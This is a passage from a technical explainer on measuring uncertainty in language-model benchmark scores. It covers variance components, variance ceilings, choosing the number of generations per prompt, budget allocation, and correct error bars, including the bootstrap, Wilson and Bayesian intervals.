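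It is better to report the negative estimate along with n and k. The total standard error needs no adjustment, because s²(p̂)/n is never negative.

### Why the spread of whole-run scores is a poor substitute

Some evaluators estimate the randomness of the answers by running the benchmark a few times and taking the variance of the overall scores. If the answers to different prompts are independent, that variance has the same expected value as ŵ/n, the estimated within-prompt part of a single run's variance. But it is calculated from only the k overall scores instead of the whole table, and a variance calculated from three or five numbers is very unreliable.

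Wang simulated five runs on 100 prompts, each with a pass probability of 0.5, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. The variance estimate from whole-run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from prompt-level marks. By standard formulas, the typical error in that setting is about 70% of the true variance for the run-based estimate and about 3% for the prompt-level estimate.

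The factor of 500 is close to the best case for the prompt-level method, because marks from evenly balanced prompts give very stable variance estimates. With a pass probability of 5% on every prompt, the same formulas give a factor of about 15. That is still a large gain, and it only requires analysing marks the evaluator already has in a different way. The run scores have one use of their own, which is to check whether something disturbed many answers in the same run.

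### How much a small pilot can reveal

Before the main evaluation, an evaluator can estimate w and σ² by running a pilot, which is a small experiment with repeated generations. These estimates give the variance ceiling, 1 + w/σ² (equal to 1/ICC), which is the largest factor by which more generations per prompt can cut the variance under the population target.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well a pilot predicts these quantities on problems outside it. For each of 14 models, they split their 99 problems at random 200 times, estimated the ICC and the ceiling from a few runs on one half, and compared the results with estimates from all five runs on the other half. They also calculated how wide a 95% interval for the ceiling would be if the pilot covered all 99 problems:

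| Runs in the pilot | Average error of the ICC | Average error of the ceiling | Width of the interval for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The median ceiling in their data was 1.34, which is 0.34 above 1, so an error of 0.25 is large by comparison. Two runs can show whether repetition is likely to help a little or a lot, but they do not measure the ceiling precisely.

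Much of the error comes from the choice of problems, since the average error is still 0.16 with five runs on each half. When Zhou and colleagues kept the problems the same, σ̂² estimated from two of the five runs differed from the five-run value by only 0.0096 on average, although the two estimates shared some data. The five-run values ranged from 0.08 to 0.22.

In the 500-prompt example, a pilot of 100 prompts with two generations each would give marks that disagree on about 20 prompts, give or take 4, so ŵ would be about 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02. With μ(1−μ) held at 0.24, the 95% range for w, from 0.06 to 0.14, corresponds to a ceiling between 1.3 and 2.4, compared with a true value of 1.7. Using the same 200 generations as four on each of 50 prompts would estimate w and σ² about as well.

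Very small pilots also underestimate the ICC on average, because it is a ratio, even though ŵ and σ̂² are unbiased. In simulations by Atenafu and colleagues with a true ICC of 0.5, estimates from 10 groups averaged 0.47 for normally distributed data and 0.44 for skewed data. With 50 groups, both averages were about 0.49. Their measurements were continuous, so the exact figures don't apply to marks of 0 and 1, but the bias is still a good reason to avoid a pilot of 10 prompts.

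An evaluator with results from many models can also fit a regression that estimates the difficulty of each question. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which split the variance into the same two components. They can give narrower intervals for accuracy on the wider population of questions, but they require more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check. For one model and one table of marks, the averages above are simpler and usually sufficient.

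A practical pilot could run as follows:

1. Draw at least 100 prompts at random from the benchmark, or use all of them if there are fewer. If the prompts come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, draw whole groups, as Miller advises.
2. Generate two or three answers to each prompt with the same model, sampling settings and grader as in the main evaluation. Send each request separately and turn off any caching of answers.
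3. Calculate ŵ, σ̂², the ICC and the ceiling from the prompt-level marks, and record n and k beside them.
4. Resample the prompts with replacement a few thousand times, keeping each prompt's marks together, and repeat the calculation to see how uncertain the ceiling is.
5. If the settings stay the same, keep the pilot's marks for the main evaluation and add generations until every prompt has the same number.

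## Choosing the number of generations per prompt

An evaluator can use pilot estimates of w and σ² to calculate how much extra generations would help before paying for them. Extra generations reduce the whole error under the fixed-benchmark target, but only the within-prompt part under the population target, where spending the same money on new prompts often improves precision more.

### The curve for the 500-prompt example

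With w = 0.10 and σ² = 0.14, the variance formulas give these standard errors in percentage points:

| Generations per prompt (k) | Total generations | Population target | Fixed-benchmark target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.19 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.73 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | | 1.67 | 0 |

Under the population target, adding a second generation per prompt lowers the error by 0.24 points. Going from five generations per prompt to ten lowers it by only 0.06 points and takes 2,500 more generations. Running k generations per prompt removes a fraction 1 − 1/k of the within-prompt part, which is half at k = 2, 80% at k = 5 and 90% at k = 10. It doesn't change the between-prompt part.

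Adding prompts reduces both parts of the error. A benchmark of 1,000 such prompts with one generation each has a standard error of 1.55 points, lower than 500 prompts could achieve with unlimited generations. Using 750 prompts with one generation each would give a standard error of 1.79 points, the same as 500 prompts with five generations each, but would take 750 generations instead of 2,500.

Under the fixed-benchmark target, the standard error is proportional to 1/√k and approaches zero as k grows, so halving it takes four times as many generations. A standard error of s, written as a fraction, requires k = w/(ns²) generations per prompt. In the example, a standard error of half a percentage point requires 0.10/(500 × 0.005²) = 8 generations per prompt.

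### The variance ceiling

Under the population target, the score's variance is (σ² + w)/n with one generation per prompt and approaches σ²/n as k grows. Dividing the first by the second gives the variance ceiling:

(σ² + w)/σ² = 1 + w/σ².

The number of prompts cancels, so the ceiling is the same for a benchmark of 50 prompts as for one of 5,000. In the example, the ceiling is 1 + 0.10/0.14 = 1.71, so using more generations per prompt can reduce the standard error by at most a factor of √1.71 = 1.31, or 24%.

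Multiplying the number of prompts by the ceiling, with one generation each, gives the same precision as unlimited generations on the original set. In the example, that takes about 857 prompts. If the ceiling is below 2, meaning the ICC is above one half, doubling the number of prompts improves precision more than any number of extra generations on the original set.

Miller works out the curve for the uniform case described earlier, where w is 1/6 and σ² is 1/12. The variance with k generations, as a fraction of the variance with one, is then

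(σ² + w/k)/(σ² + w) = (1 + 2/k)/3.

Compared with one generation per prompt, two generations cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. Adding more generations can cut it by at most two thirds, which is a factor of 3.

Miller advises choosing k so that w/k is much smaller than σ², since further generations then make little difference. With k generations, the variance exceeds its lower limit by a fraction (ceiling − 1)/k, so an evaluator who accepts an excess of 10%, or about 5% in the standard error, needs k to be at least 10 × (ceiling − 1). This is 20 generations in Miller's case and 8 in the 500-prompt example.

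### Ceilings measured on real benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues calculated the ceiling for each of the 16 models, from five providers, in their LeetCode experiment. They sent each model five requests per problem for each of two versions of the instructions. They left two models out of the pooled figures, one because users cannot control its sampling settings and the other because its output limit changed partway through the experiment.

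With the more detailed instructions, the remaining 14 models had a median ceiling of 1.34, with a range from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14% and Gemini 3 Flash's by 23%. The ceilings are low because the average model either passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems. With the shorter instructions, the median was 1.29, and no model's ceiling changed by more than 0.16.

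The individual ceilings are less certain than the median. The 95% interval for Gemini 3 Flash runs from 1.41 to 2.28, so its true ceiling could be above 2. Some of the measured w also came from the judge, because the same program can exceed a time or memory limit on one submission and not on the next. About 8% of verdicts were failures for exceeding one of these limits.

Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.3, and older, mostly smaller models. They ran four open models from 2024 on four benchmarks with 50 generations per prompt. They did not publish w and σ² separately, but their scores and standard errors are enough to calculate both.

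Qwen 2.5 7B scored 90.2% on GSM8K, so w + σ² = 0.902 × 0.098 = 0.0884. Its standard error on the 1,319 prompts was 0.65 points, and 0.0065² × 1,319 = 0.0557. Under the plug-in formula that Zhang and colleagues describe, this product equals σ² plus about 4% of w. Solving the two equations gives w = 0.034 and σ² = 0.054, so 38% of the variance of a single run is within prompts.

The same calculation for all 16 combinations gives these within-prompt shares at k = 1:

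| Benchmark | Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions) | 12,187 | 26% | 17% | 38% | 58% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 53% | 42% | 38% | 47% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 541 | 42% | 33% | 30% | 43% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 756 | 66% | 41% | 74% | 78% |

Each share could be off by two or three points, because the published standard errors are rounded and it is not certain which formula produced them. The median share is 42%, which gives a ceiling of 1.7, as in the 500-prompt example. The ceilings range from 1.2 for Llama 70B on MMLU-Pro to 4.6 for Ministral on MuSR, where unlimited generations would cut the standard error by more than half.

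This calculation requires marks of 0 and 1, because with partial credit the average score does not determine w + σ². *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models three times each on 1,000 language-teaching tasks, and a judge model awarded partial credit against a list of weighted criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 85.5% with a standard error of 0.34 points. The variance of its task means was therefore about 0.012, a tenth of what w + σ² would be for marks of 0 and 1 with the same average. That variance equals σ² + w/3, and the published averages do not show how much each term contributes. Reports of partial-credit scores should therefore include ŵ or the separate marks for each run.

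### Ceilings for newer agents

Repeated-run results for recent agents give a much wider range of ceilings than the LeetCode experiment did.

*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how quickly agents complete tasks on a computer, reports five runs of the model Astra at low effort on 50 tasks. Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six tasks. Counting only full credit as a pass, the estimated within-prompt variance ŵ is 0.008 and the estimated between-prompt variance σ̂² is 0.106. Running these 50 tasks a thousand times would therefore give a barely better estimate of how well Astra does such tasks in general than running them once.

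Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found far less consistency in a coding agent built on GLM-5.1. They chose a mid-range model to expose the variation in their benchmark. The benchmark has 16 programming scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude version of the simulated user, for a total of 32 cases. In five runs, the agent passed the automatic checks every time on 15 cases, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. These counts give ŵ = 0.128 and σ̂² = 0.074. These estimates are rough because there are few cases and the two versions of a scenario are closely related.

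*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) tests Qwen-3.8-27b on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks that an agent completes with software tools. The benchmark has about 100 tasks in each of five areas, including retail and banking support. The paper reports averages and standard errors, which are enough to calculate the within-prompt and between-prompt parts of the error if each task had at least 20 attempts.

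Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The table shows the ceilings from all four sources, calculated from their published results:

| Agent and benchmark | Source | Within-prompt share at k = 1 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, computer tasks | *cua-speedrun* | 7% | 1.08 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet with web search, FRAMES | Mustahsan and colleagues | 31% | 1.5 |
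| GPT-5 with web search, FRAMES | Mustahsan and colleagues | 51% | 2.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-27b, five areas of Thinkingbox | Milletarì and Kundu | 30–65% | 1.4–2.9 |
| GLM-5.1, programming scenarios | Podivilov and colleagues | 63% | 2.7 |

On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues measured differences of a similar size between coding agents. Devstral-2, run in their own minimal harness, passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 73% of the tasks. DeepSWE-preview, run in the R2E-Gym harness, did so on about 63%, almost the same as the model in the 500-prompt example. Multiplying the squared standard deviation between runs by 500, the number of tasks, gives a w of about 0.06 for Devstral-2 and 0.11 for DeepSWE-preview, so their ceilings are near 1.4 and 2.0. These ceilings are approximate because a standard deviation calculated from ten runs can easily be a quarter too high or too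 low.

### Why the ceilings differ

A high ceiling requires many prompts that the model solves some of the time. On the LeetCode problems, a model usually either can produce a fast enough algorithm or cannot. MuSR is multiple-choice, so a model that cannot work out the answer can still guess it. Guessing moves pass probabilities away from zero towards a common middle value, which raises w and lowers σ². This probably explains why three of the four models had their highest within-prompt shares on MuSR.

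The ceiling can be high even when w is low. Llama 70B solves most GSM8K problems every time, so its w is only 0.019 there, compared with 0.100 on MuSR. But σ² is also small on GSM8K, because nearly all the problems are easy for the model. The within-prompt share is therefore about the same on both benchmarks (42% on GSM8K and 41% on MuSR), even though Llama 70B's score would vary much less from run to run on GSM8K than on MuSR with the same number of prompts.

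The LeetCode models show a similar effect. The three with scores above 80% in the pooled figures have ceilings between 1.51 and 1.71, and the three below 45% have ceilings between 1.05 and 1.15. The strongest models have higher ceilings because there are few problems they always fail, which makes their σ² small. Their w is not unusually large. An evaluator who estimated the ceiling for last year's model should therefore estimate it again for this year's, particularly on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered.

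Training also changes the split. Milletarì and Kundu compared the original Qwen-3.8-27b with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. In all five business areas, the average score rose and the within-prompt share fell, from about 30–65% to about 20–50%, so repeated generations would help less with the trained version.

The sampling settings also matter. Zhou and colleagues warn that their ceilings apply only at temperature 0.3, and that people who sample many answers per problem commonly use 0.6 to 1.0. The shares calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results at 0.7 are mostly higher, but the models and benchmarks also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature.

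### Splitting a budget between prompts and generations

An evaluator who is building a benchmark can choose both n and k. Suppose that each new prompt costs c_p to write and check, and each generation costs c_g to produce and grade. A budget B then pays for n = B/(c_p + k·c_g) prompts. Substituting this into the variance under the population target gives

Var(score) = (σ² + w/k)(c_p + k·c_g)/B.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two of them, σ²c_p and w·c_g, do not depend on k. The term kσ²c_g grows with k, because money spent on generations is no longer available for prompts. The term w·c_p/k shrinks with k, because more generations average out more of the randomness in the answers. The sum is smallest where these last two terms are equal:

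**k\* = √(w·c_p/(σ²·c_g)).**

Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule. It does not depend on the budget, so a larger budget should go toward more prompts, with k unchanged.

Suppose that a new prompt costs as much as 100 generations and the model is the one in the example. Then k\* = √(0.714 × 100) = 8.5, and the best whole number is 8. The table shows what different values of k achieve with a budget equal to the cost of 54,000 generations:

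| Generations per prompt | Prompts the budget buys | Standard error, in points | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 535 | 2.12 | 21% |
| 2 | 529 | 1.89 | 8% |
| 4 | 519 | 1.78 | 2% |
| 8 | 500 | 1.75 | |
| 16 | 466 | 1.77 | 1% |
| 32 | 409 | 1.87 | 7% |
| 50 | 360 | 1.99 | 14% |

Any k from 4 to 16 gives a standard error within about 2% of the best, so the evaluator does not need precise estimates of w and σ². As shown earlier, a pilot of 100 prompts could easily put the ceiling between 1.3 and 2.4, for which the rule gives 5 to 12 generations. Using either 5 or 12 would raise the standard error at most about 1% above the best.

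The rule also works fairly well when the cost estimates are wrong. With the ratio of w to σ² from the LeetCode models, five generations are optimal when a problem costs between 73 and 88 times as much as a generation. Zhou and colleagues calculate that using five generations would widen the interval by only 1.3% if problems were ten times more expensive than that, and by 9% if they were ten times cheaper.

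For low costs, whole numbers matter. Going from k to k + 1 generations lowers the variance only if

c_p/c_g > k(k+1)·σ²/w.

In the example, a second generation is worthwhile once a prompt costs more than 2.8 times as much as a generation. Zhou and colleagues put the threshold for repetition on their benchmark at a cost ratio of about 3.5, where k\* passes 1. But the number of generations must be whole, so a second one becomes worthwhile only at a ratio of about 7.

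Long agent tasks can bring the ratio this low. If a task costs $200 to write and check and each attempt costs $2, the ratio is 100. If each attempt instead takes hours and costs $50, the ratio is 4, and two attempts per task are enough for the model in the example.

### When prompts are free

If prompts cost nothing (c_p = 0), the variance is (kσ² + w)·c_g/B, which increases with k. One generation per prompt is then always best under the population target, however the variance is split between the within-prompt and between-prompt parts. For the model in the example, 1,000 generations give a standard error of 1.55 points with 1,000 prompts and one generation each, 1.95 with 500 prompts and two each, and 3.87 with 100 prompts and ten each.

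Mustahsan and colleagues make the same argument for a budget of 400 generations. They find that when σ² is five times w, four trials on each of 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 40 trials on each of 10. They call this ratio typical, although it is higher than any they measured. The advice does not depend on this ratio, because the reduction would still be 65% if σ² were equal to w.

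Most evaluators use a benchmark that someone else has written, so they can add prompts without writing any until the benchmark runs out. They should run every prompt once before running any prompt twice. After that, the ceiling shows whether further passes are worthwhile. With a ceiling of 1.08, they add little precision, though a second pass is still the only way to learn what the ceiling is. Further passes help more when comparing two models, because the prompts' shared difficulty largely cancels out of the difference, and Wang found that the randomness of the answers can then make up most of the error.

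Adding prompts also has limits. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses generalizability theory to study how reliably agent benchmarks rank models. It finds that even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise that reliability by at most about 0.10, given the scaffolds tested. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools, and changing it can change which model scores higher. The budget rule holds the scaffold fixed, so it cannot show when testing a second scaffold would be a better use of the money.

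### Running part of a fixed benchmark

Under the fixed-benchmark target, n is the number of prompts in the benchmark and the evaluator cannot choose it. The between-prompt part drops out, but only if every prompt gets at least one generation. An evaluator who runs a random subset of m prompts has to estimate the average over all n from that subset, and the variance becomes

(1 − m/n)·σ²/m + w/(mk).

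Here σ² is the variance of the pass probabilities within the benchmark. The first term is the error from leaving prompts out, and it is zero when m = n. The second term depends only on the total number of generations, mk, and not on how the evaluator divides them among prompts.

Suppose the evaluator in the example can run 500 generations. One on each of the 500 prompts gives a standard error of 1.41 points. Two on each of 250 random prompts give 2.19 points, and five on each of 100 give 3.6. Concentrating the generations on fewer prompts adds the first term without reducing the second. If the evaluator can run only 250 generations, the best plan is still one on each of 250 prompts.

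When every prompt gets a run, even a small benchmark can produce a precise score for the prompts it contains. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tests agents on 26 physics engineering tasks with partial credit. After three runs of Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, the 95% interval for the average score on those tasks was 0.305 to 0.326. The interval comes from resampling the three runs, which understates the variance by a third. Correcting for this widens the interval slightly, to about 0.303 to 0.328. The interval gives little information about how well the agent would do on other engineering tasks.

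### Giving unstable prompts more generations

So far every prompt has had the same number of generations. In the example, this wastes most of them. The 200 always-solved and 100 never-solved prompts give the same result every time, so repeating them cannot reduce the error. If prompt i gets k_i generations and the score is still the plain average of the prompt means, the within-prompt part of the variance is

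(1/n²) · Σ p_i(1−p_i)/k_i.

For a given total, this is smallest when k_i is proportional to √(p_i(1−p_i)), the standard deviation of a single mark on that prompt. Survey statisticians use the same rule to decide how many people to interview in each district. For 1,000 generations on the example's 500 prompts, it gives:

| How the evaluator spends 1,000 generations | Standard error for the fixed benchmark, in points |
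|---|---|
| Two on every prompt | 1.00 |
| One on each of the 300 settled prompts, three or four on each of the others | 0.76 |
| None on the settled prompts, five on each of the others | 0.63 |

An even spread would need 2,500 generations to match the last row. But the last row assumes that the evaluator already knows which prompts the model always or never solves, and can fill in their marks without running them. The second row is a more realistic best case, though the evaluator must still know which prompts are unstable. Under the population target, the gain is smaller because the between-prompt part remains. The last row would lower the standard error from 1.95 points to 1.79.

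The gain also depends on how sharply the prompts divide into settled and unstable ones. If the pass probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Miller's case, the ideal allocation would reduce the fixed-benchmark error by only about 4%, because most prompts would get a similar number of generations.

Finding the unstable prompts requires a pilot, and a short pilot misses many of them. Suppose the evaluator runs every prompt twice, then runs another 1,000 generations only on the prompts where the two marks differed. A prompt that the model solves half the time gets two equal marks half the time, so about 100 of the 200 unstable prompts would appear stable and keep a mark of 0 or 1. The other 100 would get about ten more generations each. The standard error would be about 1.03 points, compared with 0.71 if the evaluator used the same total number of generations to run every prompt four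 times.

This procedure can also bias the score. A prompt with a pass probability of 0.9 has an 81% chance of passing both pilot runs, in which case its recorded mean stays at 1. It has an 18% chance of one pass and one failure, in which case ten more generations bring its mean to about 0.83 on average. Including the 1% chance of two failures, which leave the mean at 0, the expected mean is 0.96 instead of 0.9. The bias is downward for prompts with low pass probabilities, but the two biases cancel only if the benchmark happens to have a balanced mix of prompts.

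The evaluator can avoid the bias by using the pilot only to set the k_i and calculating the score from fresh generations, with at least one for every prompt. This discards the pilot's marks, so it makes most sense when the pilot requires no extra generations. For example, Podivilov and colleagues run their benchmark every night to catch faults in new versions of their agent. A team like this can use past runs to identify unstable cases and give those more attempts the next night. It should then average the attempts on each case before averaging over cases, rather than pool all the attempts. In the 500-prompt example, five generations on each half-solved prompt and one on each of the rest would produce, on average, 700 correct answers out of 1,300. Pooling would therefore give a score of 53.8% when the expected score is 60%.

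Automatic methods can update the allocation as results arrive. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents one for repeated scores from a judge model. The method estimates how much each answer's scores vary and sends more queries to the answers whose scores vary most. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated answers, it beat an even split of queries by a significant margin. However, it is designed to limit the largest error on any single answer, which requires queries in proportion to the variance of each answer's scores. An average over the whole benchmark requires generations in proportion to the standard deviation instead, so a method tuned for the first goal would give the most unstable prompts more generations than a benchmark score needs.

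## Computing an error bar for one model's score

Once every prompt has its k generations, the evaluator can compute an error bar from the marks. The right formula depends on which of the two targets the evaluator is estimating, and a common shortcut is wrong for both.

### One interval for each target

For the population target, the 95% interval uses the sample variance of the prompt means:

**score ± 1.96 · √(s²(p̂)/n).**

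For the fixed-benchmark target, it uses the within-prompt variance:

**score ± 1.96 · √(ŵ/(nk)).**

With five generations per prompt, the standard error of the model's score in the 500-prompt example is 1.79 points for the population of prompts and 0.63 points for the fixed benchmark. If the observed score is 60%, the 95% intervals are 56.5–63.5% for the population and 58.8–61.2% for the fixed benchmark.

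The two intervals support different claims. Suppose a buyer wants a model that solves at least 58% of such prompts. The fixed-benchmark interval is entirely above 58%, so the evaluator can conclude that the model's expected score on these 500 prompts meets the requirement. The population interval extends down to 56.5%, so the evaluator cannot conclude that the model would meet it on prompts of this kind in general.

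The fixed-benchmark interval suits a team that runs the same prompts after every change to its software. The difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 0.63 × √2 = 0.89 points, so a fall from 60% to 57% would be hard to explain by random variation in the answers.

Neither interval predicts the score of the next run. One more run on the same prompts would typically differ from the five-run average by 1.55 points, because the new run has its own within-prompt variance of w/n. The job site Indeed, which published simulations on this subject in July 2026, also warns that such intervals do not apply to a product that takes a majority vote over several answers. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each prompt correctly, the majority of three answers is right 78% of the time.

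### The pooling mistake

With five generations on each of 500 prompts, the binomial formula gives the wrong standard error if n is set to the total of 2,500 marks. It gives √(0.24/2,500), or 0.98 points, which is too small for the population target and too large for the fixed benchmark.

The formula assumes 2,500 independent draws, but the five answers to each prompt share its difficulty. Miller calls the pooled standard error inconsistent, meaning it does not approach the right value even with unlimited data. With 100 generations per prompt, the pooled standard error in the example would be 0.22 points, while the true standard error for the population would still be 1.68.

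To find the size of the mistake, divide the correct variance for the population by the pooled one:

[(σ² + w/k)/n] ÷ [(σ² + w)/(nk)] = (kσ² + w)/(σ² + w) = 1 + (k−1)·ICC.

The pooled standard error is therefore too small by a factor of **√(1 + (k−1)·ICC)**. In the example, this factor is √(1 + 4 × 0.583) = 1.83, so the corrected standard error is 0.98 × 1.83 = 1.79. Survey statisticians call the expression under the root the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, so these 2,500 answers give the same precision as 750 independent ones.

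For the fixed benchmark, the correct variance is w/(nk). The pooled standard error is too large by a factor of √((σ² + w)/w), which equals 1/√(1−ICC) and does not depend on k. In the example, the factor is 1.55.

Zhou and colleagues measured both errors on their LeetCode data, with five runs per problem. The table gives the full widths of the 95% intervals, in percentage points, for three of their models:

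| Model | Pooled | Population target | Fixed-benchmark target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

Across 14 models, the pooled interval was a median of 2.05 times too narrow for the population and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed benchmark, close to the 1.99 and 1.98 predicted from the median ICC of 0.744. The factor for the population hardly varied between models, but the factor for the fixed benchmark ranged from 1.55 to 4.50 because 1/√(1−ICC) rises steeply as the ICC approaches 1.

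Correct intervals leave many leaderboard ranks uncertain. When Zhou and colleagues resampled the problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models at the 95% level, including both pairs in the top three. The 95% interval for rank covered two to four positions for all but one model. These results concern the population target. For the 99 problems alone, using the published within-prompt variances would separate eight or nine pairs instead of three.

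### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated resampling of the data. The one-level bootstrap, also known as the cluster bootstrap, works as follows:

1. Draw n prompts at random from the n in the benchmark, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all k marks of each prompt drawn, and average them to get a resampled score.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a few thousand times.
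4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled scores as the ends of the interval.

The two-level bootstrap adds a draw between steps 1 and 2. For each prompt drawn, it picks k marks at random, with replacement, from that prompt's k marks.

The extra draw counts part of the within-prompt variance twice, because the prompt means already include the randomness of the answers. It overstates the variance by the same amount as the plug-in formula of Zhang and colleagues. In the 500-prompt example with five generations per prompt, this gives a standard error of 1.88 points instead of 1.79.

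Zhou and colleagues use the two-level version anyway. In their simulations, double-counting widened the interval by only 0.3% to 4.8%, which roughly made up for percentile intervals being slightly too narrow with 99 problems.

That trade works only when the ICC is high. Indeed's engineers simulated a model with 70% accuracy and an ICC of about 0.025, meaning nearly all the variance was within prompts. With 200 prompts and five generations each, the one-level interval contained the true accuracy in 95.2% of trials and was 5.9 points wide. The two-level interval contained it in 98.9% of trials and was 7.8 points wide, 31% wider than necessary. The one-level interval is the better default because evaluators can trust it without knowing the ICC.

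Indeed's engineers also tried drawing a single mark from each resampled prompt. The resulting intervals were as wide as those from one run, and with five generations per prompt they contained the true accuracy every time. The score averages all five generations, so it is less noisy than these intervals indicate.

For average accuracy, the one-level bootstrap and the formula give nearly the same error bar, with widths of 5.92 and 5.94 points in the same simulation. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Indeed's engineers prefer it as a general tool because the same steps work for measures that lack a simple formula. An evaluator who reports only accuracy can use the formula.

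Zhou and colleagues tested all these intervals for coverage, which is the share of simulated datasets whose interval contains the true value. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 99 problems and five runs for each of three models, drawing pass probabilities from beta distributions matched to the real results. A good 95% interval should have a coverage of 95% for its own target. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the three models:

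| Interval | Coverage of the population mean | Coverage of the fixed-benchmark mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled answers | 60–72% | 99.6–100% |
| Formula with s²(p̂)/n | 92.7–94.9% | 100% |
| One-level bootstrap | 93.5–94.8% | 100% |
| Two-level bootstrap | 94.9–95.6% | 100% |
| Formula with ŵ/(nk) | 12–48% | 91.3–94.5% |
| Bootstrap of marks, prompts kept fixed | 11–46% | 86–91% |

Choosing the wrong target for the interval causes more error than any choice between formula and bootstrap. If a reader used the fixed-benchmark interval to estimate a model's score on new problems, it would miss the true score at least half the time, and almost nine times in ten for the model with the highest ICC.

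The last row shows a fault in the obvious bootstrap for the fixed benchmark, which keeps every prompt and redraws only its marks. It uses p̂(1−p̂) without the k/(k−1) correction, so its intervals are only √((k−1)/k) times the correct width, which makes them 11% too narrow with five generations and 29% too narrow with two. The formula with ŵ avoids this problem. Its coverage was lowest, at 91.3%, for the model modelled on Qwen-Turbo, probably because few of that model's problems had mixed results, which made ŵ uncertain.

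### Small benchmarks

The formulas above produce normal intervals, which assume that the score follows a bell curve. This assumption works well with thousands of prompts and badly with a few dozen. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with one answer each, for models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also had coverage below 95%.

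The normal interval fails worst when a model gets every problem right or every problem wrong. If a model solves all 15 problems of a mathematics competition, the observed variance is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 2% fails all 100 prompts of a benchmark about 13% of the time, and the interval then runs from 0% to 0%. A bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling identical results always gives the same score.

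For one answer per prompt, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy θ for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from θ and not from the observed score. With z = 1.96, solving for θ gives

[μ̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(μ̂(1−μ̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The other replacement is the Bayesian interval, which is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures. This distribution comes from assuming that every accuracy is equally likely, then updating on the data. For 15 passes out of 15, the Wilson interval is 79.6–100% and the Bayesian interval is 79.4–99.8%. For 300 passes out of 500, the Wilson interval is 55.6–64.2% and the normal interval is 55.7–64.3%, so using the safer Wilson method changes little on a larger benchmark.

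Arawjo (2026) gives similar advice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, based on simulations with 15 to 100 prompts. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail marks and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 prompts. The bootstraps tested by Zhou and colleagues and by Indeed did well at about 100 prompts, but the average accuracy in those simulations was never very close to 0 or 1. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a safe number of prompts because it depends on the data.

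Both replacements assume independent marks, so the evaluator cannot simply enter all n·k answers. For the population target, the evaluator can reasonably replace n in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size, nk/(1 + (k−1)·ICC). Arawjo's evalstats package includes a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves validation of that version to later work.

The adaptation needs an estimate of the ICC, which can't be computed when all the marks agree. Suppose a model passes all five attempts at each of 30 prompts. For the population of prompts, the cautious choice is n = 30, which gives a Wilson interval of 88.6–100%. For the fixed benchmark, pooling all 150 answers is acceptable here and gives 97.5–100%, because answers to a given set of prompts are independent, and unequal pass probabilities make their total vary less than equal ones with the same average would.

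### Bayesian models for repeated generations

Bowyer and colleagues suggest a hierarchical model for repeated generations, meaning one that estimates the spread of pass probabilities along with their mean. They tested such a model on questions that come in related groups, and it carries over if each prompt is a group and its generations are the members. Pass probabilities then follow a beta distribution with mean μ and a concentration d, which equals a + b in the earlier notation. The calculation has four steps:

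1. Draw many pairs of μ and d from a prior, which is a distribution that expresses what is plausible before seeing the data. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior for μ and a prior with mean 1 for d.
2. For each pair, calculate the probability of the observed number of passes on every prompt, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Resample the pairs in proportion to the products.
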